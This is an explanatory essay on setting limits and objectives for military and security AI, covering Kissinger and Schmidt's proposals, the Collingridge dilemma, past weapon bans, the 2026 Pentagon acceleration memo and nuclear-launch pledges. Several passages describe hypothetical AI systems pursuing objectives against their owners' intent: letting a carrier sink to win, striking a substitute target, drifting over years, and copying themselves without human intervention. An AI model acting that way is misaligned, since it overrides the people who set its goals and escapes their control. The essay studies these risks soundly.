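# Setting Limits and Objectives for AI Before It Enters Military and Security Use

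## What it means to set limits and objectives before AI enters security use

Armed forces, intelligence services, police and border agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, recognise faces and vehicles, recommend targets and, in some cases, guide weapons. These organisations, with their command chains and equipment, form the security structure through which a state defends itself and keeps order. Integration is the point at which their plans, staffing or command decisions come to depend on an AI system. The proposal to set limits and objectives is that a government should write down, before integration, what the system is for and what it must never do.

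Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021), in *The Age of AI*, brought the proposal to a general readership. Henry Kissinger was a former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their model was nuclear arms control, but with limits and objectives set before the technology entered use. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt noted that strategists had developed the nuclear doctrines after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first Soviet bomb. He wanted AI to be discussed before a tragedy.

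### The 2021 proposal and its sequel

On military matters, the three feared speed most. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes their demand that states keep AIs which outpace human decision-makers from "undertaking irretrievable actions with strategic consequences". In TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, an interview with him and Schmidt, Kissinger explained that an attack may unfold faster than a human brain can analyse it. This gives the defender a reason to automate the response, which may then follow a judgment the defender would never have made. Schmidt's worst case was launch on warning, in which a state fires on a signal that an attack is coming, before any weapon has landed. If a computer both reads the signal and gives the order, a faulty reading can start a war.

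Unpredictability made this worse. Kissinger told TIME that nobody had tested on a broad scale what happens when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. He compared this with 1914, when governments had planned their mobilisations so tightly that none could stop without putting itself at a disadvantage.

The book's recommendations to states follow from these fears. Rival leaders should talk regularly and compare doctrines so each side knows the other's red lines. Nuclear powers should review their fail-safe systems for the risk of cyberattacks on command and early warning. The major AI powers should use diplomacy and the threat of force to keep the technology from those who want it for unacceptably destructive purposes. People should bear final responsibility for using advanced weapons in a crisis, with agreed methods for giving them more time to decide. Gardels quotes the book's warning that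 "if a crisis comes, it will be too late to begin discussing these issues."

Kissinger made the most general version of this demand at the Council on Foreign Relations, when discussing whether the United States or China was ahead. He said a technological lead is not decisive for a country that cannot explain its use of the technology. Americans had to be clear about what they were "trying to avoid and why", which defines the limit, and what they were "trying to achieve, and why", which defines the objective.

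The book accepts that states will have to automate their defences, and it asks them to keep human control while doing so rather than calling for a ban. Schmidt had also chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* takes the position that forces can lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator authorises the use. A review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, finds the book too mild. It recalls an earlier essay in which Kissinger expected AI to make faster and larger mistakes than people do, and finds no trace of that view in the book. This seems too harsh for the military passages, where the main worry is fast and irreversible machine error.

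Later scholarship has narrowed the worry. Horowitz (2026) lists several ways AI could unsettle relations between nuclear powers, including machine miscalculation, accidents and the pace of AI-enabled warfare. But he argues that the effect will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. On that view, a state confident that it can retaliate has less reason to automate the decision to launch. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, a human override in that decision slows the response and may open a window of vulnerability, but the delay can also give diplomats time to defuse a crisis.

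Kissinger had doubted that AI arms control would work. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) reports his reasoning that states would develop AI weapons in secret because an opponent's ignorance is itself an advantage. In October 2023, the month before he died, he nevertheless called for arms control in an essay with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) urged the American and Chinese presidents to open talks and argued that restraints must come "before AI is built into the security structure of each society". Schmidt has continued to discuss the subject. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) records his conversation with Allison about *Genesis*, a further book that Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and Craig Mundie.

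### Limits and objectives

An objective is what people build or tell a system to achieve, as specified in its scoring or instructions. A limit is a condition the system must never break, whatever it would gain by doing so. A penalty is weaker than a limit, because a system that only loses points for hitting a passenger plane can make up the loss with enough successes elsewhere.

In this invented example, a system defends a harbour against drones. On an ordinary day it detects 1,000 flying objects, of which 20 are hostile drones. The other 980 are birds, civilian drones and light aircraft. Its objective is to stop hostile drones before they reach the ships, and its limit is never to fire on an aircraft with people aboard.

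A government that specifies only a limit or only an objective has not fully said what it wants, because a system can satisfy one and fail the other. A system that never fires stays within the limit, but all 20 drones reach the ships. If it shoots down everything in the air, it meets the objective but kills the pilots of the light aircraft.

Writing both an objective and a limit doesn't guarantee that a system will do what people want. A third version of the system might stop the 20 hostile drones and spare every crewed aircraft, but also destroy all the civilian drones over the bay because nobody thought to protect them. It would have met its objective and kept its limit while committing many false engagements, which are attacks on things that were not lawful targets. The fault is a specification error, a gap between what people wanted and what they wrote in the objective or limit.

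Kissinger and Schmidt gave several examples of such gaps. Kissinger told TIME that an operator may tell a weapon he wants Target A, and the weapon may identify something else that fits the criteria even better. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt imagined a computer that correctly calculates that victory requires letting the enemy sink an aircraft carrier with some five thousand people aboard, and lets it happen. He was almost certain that no human would make that choice. Commanders have knowingly accepted large losses to win, which gives some reason to doubt him. But his example shows how an objective such as "win" can leave out a limit that the people who set it took for granted.

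At the same lecture, Kissinger described a slower version of the problem. He said that a machine with the same purpose as its owners but a slightly different interpretation of the means may, after five years, be far from doing what they thought it was doing. In earlier remarks reported by Gizmodo, he had asked how anyone could modify a weapon designed for a certain task when conditions change. The carrier, Target A and the five-year drift are all thought experiments, but Schmidt's remaining example concerned systems already in use. In his account, social media companies seek revenue, which comes from engagement, and outrage produces the most engagement, so their platforms came to spread outrage. This simplifies a complicated history, and the example involves no direct deaths, but it shows the same gap between what a system is set to maximize and what people want from it.

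### Three kinds of system

"Military AI" covers machines with little in common, and a limit has to fit the machine.

- An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person.
- A decision-support system is software that recommends targets, assessments or plans to a person who decides.
- A general-purpose model is one that developers train for many tasks and that someone adapts to security use afterwards. Large language models are the familiar case, and Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) names Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as prominent examples of models that users can customise for military work.

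The harbour could buy any of the three kinds of system. An autonomous weapon would pick a radar track and launch an interceptor. A decision-support system would mark the track red on a screen, and an officer of the watch would decide whether to fire. A general-purpose model might arrive as an office tool for writing shift reports, and somebody might later ask it to rank the day's tracks by threat.

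Suppose the government adopts a rule that no weapon may fire without a person's approval. The rule constrains the autonomous weapon. The decision-support system already complies, because an officer presses the button every time. But if she approves each red mark within a second because the software is usually right, the software has in effect chosen the target. The rule does not require human judgment in the full sense, which is a person's informed decision about a use of force, made with the time and the power to refuse. It also does not cover the language model, which is not a weapon and which the port bought for paperwork. Conversely, a rule that a language model must refuse to name targets would not affect the seeker in an interceptor, which produces no text.

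In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military systems by what they do, from intelligence processing and target recommendation to swarms, logistics and office administration. They find that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another, and therefore conclude that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such. They add that whether a use is permissible usually depends far more on the context and conditions of use than on the system itself. For example, an interceptor may be acceptable over open water but not above a crowded quay.

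*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) defines the systems that need special rules more broadly, by function, as those in which AI takes part in targeting, advising or decision-making. That definition would cover all three versions of the harbour system, including the report-writing model once it ranks a track. But "advising" could also cover a good deal of harmless software.

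The two approaches can be combined. A system's function can determine whether it needs a limit, and the kind of system can then determine what that limit should be. Some such division is necessary because real products combine different kinds of system. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir that pools satellite, radar and other data. It uses one set of models to detect objects and another to read text. According to Palantir, it sends alerts when user-defined conditions are met and answers questions in plain English.

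Broad categories have caused problems before. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, under way since 2014, suffered from the lack of an agreed definition. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) says an absolute ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is widely available and has many civilian uses. The remaining option is to set limits on particular functions.

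### When "before" is

Integration is gradual. At the harbour it might begin with a trial, in which the system runs alongside the existing watch while the officers still make every decision by their own methods. Use becomes routine when the officers check the screen before the sky. Dependence comes later, perhaps without anyone deciding on it, as the port reduces the watch, the experienced spotters retire, and the defence plan assumes a speed of reaction that only the machine can deliver. Switching the system off, a minor matter during the trial, then leaves the ships undefended.

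The war in Ukraine shows how small the steps toward autonomous weapons can be. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how Russian jamming kept cutting the link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones. The Ukrainians tried new tactics and worked on kilometres-long fibre-optic cables, which an enemy can cut. Some of their weapons now have last-mile autonomy, where the drone guides itself over the final stretch to the target. Each change was a response to an immediate problem with the radio link, and together they moved part of the engagement from a pilot to an algorithm.

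Setting limits "before" AI enters security use can mean before the purchase, before the trial, before the first live use, or before the organisation gives up its older way of doing the job. A government that sets limits before the purchase can still decline to buy the system or demand a different design. If it waits until the people who did the job the older way have retired, the same limits may require it to hire and train people again. General-purpose models add more starting dates, because each new task may begin without a purchase or an announcement. People disagree about which date a government should choose and what it loses by waiting.

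For some functions, it is too late to set limits before militaries first use AI, but limits can still be set before they rely on it further. Militaries have had decision-support software since the 1970s, according to Wood and colleagues, though the early versions ran on hand-written decision trees and the newer ones learn from data. The Belfer Center lists MetaConstellation and Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems as tools that forces have already used for targeting in active conflicts.

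Kissinger and Allison also tie their deadline to two events that may not happen at the same time. They explain "built into the security structure" as the time before machines begin to set their own objectives. In 2023 they wrote that some experts expected machines to do this within five years; two years earlier, Schmidt had put it about fifteen years away. Such forecasts change quickly, and integration can go ahead regardless. The harbour could come to depend entirely on a system that pursues exactly the objective its owners gave it, so a government that watches for machines with their own goals may miss the deadline by years.

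### The order of the work

A government that takes up the proposal has to decide when its rules take effect, since the date determines how much it can still change. It then chooses which functions it will not hand to a machine. For the rest, it writes the objective and turns the law and its rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom a force may use weapons) into limits a machine can follow. Written limits will not work for some decisions, and for those it must specify the points at which a person uses judgment.

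Testing comes next, including deciding who may grant a waiver, the official permission to skip a required review or test. Because private companies supply much of the technology, their contracts with the government must also preserve the limits. A term such as "any lawful use" lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, without further limits from the supplier. After deployment, someone inside the government needs the power to enforce the written rules. Police, border and domestic intelligence agencies need their own limits because they act mostly on civilians and outside the law of war. Agreement with other states comes last, in line with Kissinger and Allison, who wanted a national discussion before an international one.

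## Deciding whether to set limits before or after fielding

Fielding is when an armed force gives a system to the units that will use it in operations. A government that sets limits before fielding knows little about how the system will behave in service, but if it waits, it may be unable to afford much change. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes a short version of it, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

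### Collingridge's dilemma

People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge thought at least one of these conditions usually fails. In his example, manufacturers and governments could easily have changed the car's design and use in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these problems but could do little about them quickly, because so much had come to depend on the car that would have to change with it.

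Suppose the port in the harbour example wants a new rule that no interceptor may launch while a ferry is within 500 metres. Before the purchase, adding the rule takes one line in the tender. Once the government has signed the contract, the supplier has to agree to the change and will charge for it. Once officers have trained on a screen that doesn't show ferries, they need retraining. If the port's doctrine, its settled way of fighting, depends on reacting faster than the rule would allow, commanders have to rewrite the defence plan and perhaps buy more interceptors. And if only the original supplier can alter the software, the port has little say over the price. By waiting, though, the port has learned how often ferries and drones turn up together.

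Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and soon undo the small harm it does. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers neglected his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open, managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The port could follow this advice by buying from two suppliers and keeping some of its human spotters.

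All of this costs money, and Croy mainly objects that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to spend. That depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held nobody could predict. Croy thinks such knowledge comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Many military systems are like the electric car in this respect. Armed forces have run automated air defences for decades, so the port can expect its officers to trust the screen too much, even if it can't foresee the particular faults of this software. A general-purpose model that people keep putting to new tasks is more like the car in 1908, because its effects are harder to forecast.

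### Two weapons that states restricted early

In 1899, the states at the First Hague Peace Conference agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, recounts this history in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). An American delegate, Captain Crozier, argued that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit people with no connection to the fighting, without helping the side that dropped them. He expected the technology to improve, so he proposed the five-year term.

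The ban on dropping projectiles from balloons expired in September 1905, and by the second Hague conference in 1907 there were steerable airships and early aeroplanes. France, then the leading air power, opposed an extension. Germany, which had a large fleet of airships, and Russia, which was building one, did not sign. Britain and the United States signed, but their air programmes were negligible. The new version was to last until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. It has had almost no effect. It stopped binding anyone in a war once a state outside the agreement joined, and in 1942 the US War Department announced that it would not observe it.

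Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, examined this and earlier cases and found no instance in modern history of a state voluntarily giving up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. Conferences had managed to ban poison, soft-nosed bullets and bombs from free balloons because armies lost little by giving them up.

The ban on blinding lasers began just as unpromisingly. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was deputy head of the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. One meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban had argued that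 blinding a soldier was better than killing him.

In early 1995 two weapons came close to production. A Chinese company was marketing a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet advertising its power to injure eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Governments could no longer treat the problem as remote. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon, and on 1 September the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban. States adopted the protocol on 13 October. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reports that the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser little more than a month after the Army awarded the first production contract. The contract was for 20 weapons at $12 million, and the Army expected the programme to reach $250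 million.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, found that no party had broken the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict.

Military value explains much of the difference. A senior Pentagon official told Arkin that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people, whereas by 1907 several powers had plans for aircraft. Substitutes also mattered. Armies kept lasers for range-finding and marking targets, and Crootof notes that lasers that dazzle people temporarily can often do the same job as lasers that blind them permanently.

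The 1995 ban also drew a clearer line than the 1899 one. The 1899 text covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which soon included every useful aircraft. The 1995 text covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. To reach agreement, the negotiators left out a ban on production, which would have needed intrusive inspection, and exempted accidental blinding by other military lasers.

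Timing also helped the restriction on blinding lasers. By the time states agreed to it, engineers had built and tested prototypes, and the US had taken two types to the Gulf War without using them. States therefore knew what they were giving up, and no army yet relied on it. By contrast, states restricted balloons before anyone could use them well, so nobody knew how valuable they would be. The best time to set a limit is probably after a prototype works but before armies depend on the weapon, though this period may be short.

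It is disputed whether the laser ban is a model for AI. Human Rights Watch urged states in 2015 to follow it with an early ban on fully autonomous weapons, and argued that the power of these weapons to transform war made a ban more pressing. Crootof compiled twelve factors that have helped weapon bans succeed, and found that only one, public campaigning, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She noted that states already had such weapons, that the weapons could react faster than people, and that nobody agreed where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden ones. Human Rights Watch was arguing about how much a ban is needed, while Crootof was considering whether states would accept one. Her argument is strong against a broad treaty but weaker against narrow limits that a government sets for its own forces, because these do not require rivals to agree. She also thought that states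 may regulate weapons they will not prohibit.

### The case for speed

A government can also decide that early limits do more harm than good. The US defence department, now called the Department of War (2026), took this position in a strategy memorandum that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January 2026. Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. He argues that the side that learns faster will win, and that forces learn by using systems. He wants AI in operators' hands, feedback within days, and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. He started seven projects, from drone swarms to office software, and gave each a single responsible leader and six months to produce a first demonstration.

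He explicitly tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely what a system does matches what people want from it. He does not estimate either risk.

He treats oversight as an obstacle partly because he regards many of the department's procedures as leftovers from older information technology and ways of fighting. Commercial models change within months, so troops get outdated ones if approval is slow. He also wants officials to judge risks "as if we were at war", when a late system can lead to deaths just as a faulty one can. He therefore lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with hiring rules and restrictions on sharing data, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The same memorandum calls for contracts that allow any lawful use.

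There are good reasons to field a weapon early and learn from its use. An official who approves a faulty weapon may face an inquiry, while one who delays a good weapon rarely does, so a bureaucracy left to itself will probably be too slow. Learning from use is also close to what Collingridge recommended, as long as the mistakes do little damage. Croy accepts that giving up some flexibility can be reasonable when time is short. Hegseth also requires designs with replaceable parts that another company can work on without the main contractor's help, which is the kind of remedy Collingridge proposed.

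Other orders push the opposite way. Hegseth tells the department to rebuild its procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first designed, and exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. Orders like these make a force dependent on a technology. He asks for success to be measured by speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but not by errors. Units have to notice mistakes to learn quickly, and a unit that reports only how quickly it adopted a system may learn little about whether it works. The memorandum also demands the same haste for tasks where someone can correct an error the next morning, such as writing a shift report, and tasks where nobody can, such as engaging a target. One of the seven projects is to develop AI agents for work that extends to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

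Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, replied in March in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He agrees that the department must adopt AI faster and that the strategy is right to focus on speed, but he blames slow bureaucracies, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, rather than ethics policy, for holding adoption back. He gives no measurements for this, but most of the blockers Hegseth lists are of the same kind. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the memorandum as the Pentagon's third acceleration strategy in four years, which suggests that orders to hurry don't remove the causes of delay.

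Scharre's best evidence is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in fatal incidents in 2003. People were involved in both decisions, but the automation left them with a poor understanding of what the system was doing. After the second incident, the US military in effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the Iraq invasion. The Patriot was already an established, tested system, so the case is a reason to test systems with their crews in realistic conditions after purchase as well as before.

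Procurement scholars add that the department needs experienced staff to judge case by case whether to waive checks, and that it has been losing such staff.

The harbour example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that the existing watch stops 16 of the 20 hostile drones each day and the new system would stop 19. Each day of delay then lets three more drones through, or 90 in a month. Waiting is worthwhile if

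p × H > D × b

where D is the number of days of delay and b is the harm that each day does. On the other side, p is the chance that the delay reveals a serious fault in time, and H is the harm the fault would otherwise do before someone corrected it. Hegseth in effect assumes that the right-hand side is usually larger. But H differs greatly between an office tool and an interceptor, and it grows as the port becomes dependent and corrections take longer. The value of p depends on what the government does with the time. If it tests nothing, p is close to zero and the delay is pure loss.

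### Moratoria, stages and expiry dates

A moratorium forbids a use for a period or until somebody meets a condition. The 1899 declaration was a moratorium that stopped states from dropping bombs but let them keep improving aircraft, and in the meantime they learned that aircraft were useful. A moratorium makes most sense where one failure could do great, irreversible harm. Scharre's example is malicious software that copies itself. Its makers can't add limits once it is loose. The Stuxnet worm of 2010 spread far beyond its Iranian target, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya worm of 2017 had no such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage.

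Staged fielding lets a system do more as it meets conditions. The port might use these stages, with invented figures:

| Stage | What the system may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Classify objects while the watch ignores its output | 30 days without marking a crewed aircraft as hostile |
| Advice | Recommend targets to an officer, with the full watch on duty | Officers catch at least 9 in 10 false marks planted as a test |
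| Limited fire | Launch over open water after an officer approves | 90 days without a false engagement, and a successful drill with the system off |
| Full use | Launch across the bay after an officer approves | Permission ends after a year unless the government renews it |

Meeting the first condition is only weak evidence that errors are rare. If a system makes no errors in 30 days, the usual statistical upper bound on its error rate (at 95% confidence, with errors independent and conditions unchanged) is three divided by 30, or 0.1 errors a day. The system could therefore still average one error every ten days. To show by trial alone that errors come less than once a year, the port would need three years without an error, during which nearly 3,300 additional drones would get through, and no government under attack would wait that long. Stages help because they also reduce the harm from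 errors that the trial missed, for instance by keeping the first live shots over open water.

Staging fails when the conditions become a formality, or when the port dismisses its spotters to save money before the last stage. The port then has the drawbacks of dependence without the evidence that was supposed to justify them.

Limits that expire unless renewed help prevent rules from staying in force after the reasons for them are gone, but the balloon declarations show two ways to choose the expiry date badly. The 1899 ban ended automatically, so states that wanted to bomb from the air could refuse to renew it. The 1907 ban was due to end with an event that never happened, so it never expired, though nobody followed it. A government acting alone can make the permission expire instead of the limit, as in the last row of the table, so that those who want to keep using the system have to produce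 the evidence for renewing it.

The choice between these options should depend on the evidence on each side of the inequality. The port has reason to shorten the stages if attacks that the old watch can't stop are becoming more frequent, or if the crew has noticed the system's errors at once and the engineers have fixed them within days. It has reason to go back a stage if nobody can explain an error, or if a software update changes the system so much that the earlier trial in effect tested a different one. If the watch fails its drill with the system switched off, the port should slow down even if the system has never made a mistake, because the port is losing the ability to do without the system.

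## Choosing which functions AI may not perform

After deciding when its limits take effect, a government has to choose which tasks no machine may do under any conditions. It can forbid a function, such as launching nuclear weapons; a property, such as having unpredictable effects; or a kind of target, such as people. The wording of the ban determines which systems escape it and how little a supplier has to change to make a forbidden system permitted.

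### Functions, properties and targets

A ban on a function applies to any machine that performs it, however the machine works, and an inspector can often check compliance by finding out who gave the order. But a machine may still determine the outcome by performing tasks close to the forbidden one. In the harbour example, if the port is forbidden to let a machine decide to fire, the supplier can call the machine's decision a recommendation and add a button for the officer of the watch, without changing the software.

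A supplier cannot escape a ban on a property of a weapon by renaming the weapon's task. The ICRC (2021) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The law of war already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) compares using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind, and gives as likely examples some swarms and weapons whose software keeps learning after activation. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover use as well as design, so an interceptor that is acceptable over open sea could be forbidden above a crowded bay. It would not cover weapons that cause terrible harm predictably, such as a buried mine that explodes under whoever steps on it.

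How many weapons this ban covers depends on what counts as an explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that machine learning is fundamentally statistical. Machine learning can show that certain inputs go with certain outputs, but it cannot by itself show why. The ban therefore covers almost every weapon that uses machine learning to choose targets if users must know why the weapon picked its target, but far fewer if a good test record is enough.

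The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty", but doubts that a probability distribution alone lets commanders anticipate what a learning swarm will do. Gunners have long relied on such distributions, because shells fired from the same gun do not all land in the same place. A government that adopts this ban therefore needs to set a maximum error rate and say how to measure it. Otherwise, suppliers can simply declare their products predictable.

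The ICRC's other proposed ban covers autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Its legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look like one about to shoulder it. A white flag means surrender to some states and an offer to talk to others. Nobody can write all such signs into a target profile, the set of shapes, speeds or heat signatures that triggers the weapon. Tanks and warships are easier cases because they are military objects by nature. The ICRC also argues on ethical grounds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies.

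Better sensors might one day recognise surrender and weaken the legal argument, but the ethical argument does not depend on accuracy. It also applies to the crew inside a tank. The ICRC accepts this, but calls the concern "most acute" when a weapon targets people directly. It draws the line there partly for practical reasons. In 2021 it knew of no such weapons in use apart from landmines, and there was a precedent in the 1997 treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. According to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president have since warned that the world is "dangerously close" to machines targeting people autonomously.

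A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is easy to evade by setting a weapon to attack objects such as rifles or motorcycles, because it will also hit whoever is holding or riding them. The definition of an autonomous weapon leaves gaps too. The ICRC does not count a drone that locks on to a target its pilot has already chosen, so Ukraine's last-mile drones could stay outside the ban. A drone that loses its target and picks a similar one would be banned, though the two might differ only in software. Some borders and military bases have remote-controlled sentry guns that already select people, although, as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each shot. An inspector could not tell by looking at such a gun whether it still needed that authorisation, and the ICRC warned that a software upgrade "or even just a change of doctrine" could make remote-controlled weapons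 autonomous.

### Nuclear launch

Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a function to forbid AI from performing. A mistake could kill millions of people, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to let a computer make that decision. The essay also lists nuclear powers' pledges. The United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France endorsed nearly the same wording for its own decisions. Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times, however it uses AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

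These pledges cover different parts of one process. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and analysts judge whether it is real. Planners offer targets and options, the leader decides, and a chain of command passes the order to the crews. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the leader's decision. The British wording is vaguer but most naturally means much the same. The American and French wording also covers actions that inform the decision, which seems to include warning. Even this wording requires only that a person be involved, so it permits AI at every step.

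The essay shows that keeping a human in the loop may guarantee little. It describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader is human, but everything she knows comes from the machine. People also tend to defer to computers, a habit called automation bias.

In November 1979, someone caused a false alarm by loading a training tape into a working American command computer, which then showed signs of a Soviet attack. The essay argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have believed the tape, because a realistic exercise contains the same data as a real attack. This is a judgment, not an experimental result, and a system with a separate feed from the radars might have noticed the conflict. Either way, recognizing the false alarm required information that was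 not on the tape. A rule for warning systems should therefore require both a person and a source of information independent of the AI.

AI could also reduce error. The essay suggests that it could resolve conflicting signals faster, which would leave a leader more time to think. It could predict which missile parts are about to fail, help planners choose flight paths before a crisis, and help control access to the weapons. A ban on all AI in nuclear systems would give up these benefits, including uses as harmless as the auto-complete in a word processor. The yearly risk of a launch on a false alarm is roughly

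f × a

where f is the number of false alarms a year that reach the leader, and a is the chance that she launches on any one of them. If AI halves f, the risk falls only as long as a less than doubles. Automation bias is a reason to expect a to rise, because a leader who has seen fewer false alarms will probably trust the next one more. The public cannot estimate either number, and the essay notes that no country's specific uses of AI in nuclear command are publicly known.

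Nuclear posture affects decision time at least as much as software does, because a state with a secure second strike can wait before responding. The Elders' *Humanity Threshold Declaration* asks nuclear-armed states to lengthen decision time and move away from launch on warning. Nobel laureates have also called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Such a treaty would cover much more than the launch decision, but governments would have to agree on what counts as reckless.

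The UN General Assembly also adopted a wider rule on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

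Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that France voted against the text in committee, even though the resolution takes note of the French pledge. The United States also voted no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States objected to a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, because it might lead to "a global governance regime". This objection is to international control of the technology, so the American vote against the narrower text is weak evidence that Washington wants to automate a launch. It does suggest that a state may accept a limit in its own words and still refuse one that other states have written.

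A ban on automated launch would also fail to prevent some nuclear dangers. In one example from the essay, AI helps an enemy find missile submarines, which might tempt that enemy to strike first. In another, an AI has authority to attack satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the other side may think a nuclear attack is coming, even though no AI is used in a nuclear system.

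### What the published lists forbid

The Biden administration issued the most detailed government list in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred American agencies from nine uses of AI. Most concerned civil rights and immigration, including several involving profiling and surveillance. The others covered nuclear decisions, estimates of civilian casualties, and intelligence reports based entirely on AI.

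Many of the list's prohibitions were conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate casualties before a strike if they had tested it rigorously and if trained staff oversaw the estimates. They could circulate an intelligence report "based solely on AI outputs" if they warned its readers. Such conditions keep useful tools available but make evasion easier. An analyst who added one fact of her own could argue that the report was no longer based solely on AI. The list also applied only where an agency acted with the "intent or purpose" of doing something forbidden, so it did not clearly cover harm that officials foresaw but did not intend.

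The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public letter from September 2025, is much broader and less exact. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, according to SpaceDaily. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but the letter does not specify any. The organisers gave examples separately, which eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* divides into uses, such as deploying lethal weapons, and behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human intervention. A ban on a behaviour, like a ban on a property, applies whatever the owner meant the system to do.

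| | ICRC proposals | White House framework, 2024 | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it draws the line | By property and by target | Mostly by function, often with conditions | No line in the letter; examples by use and behaviour |
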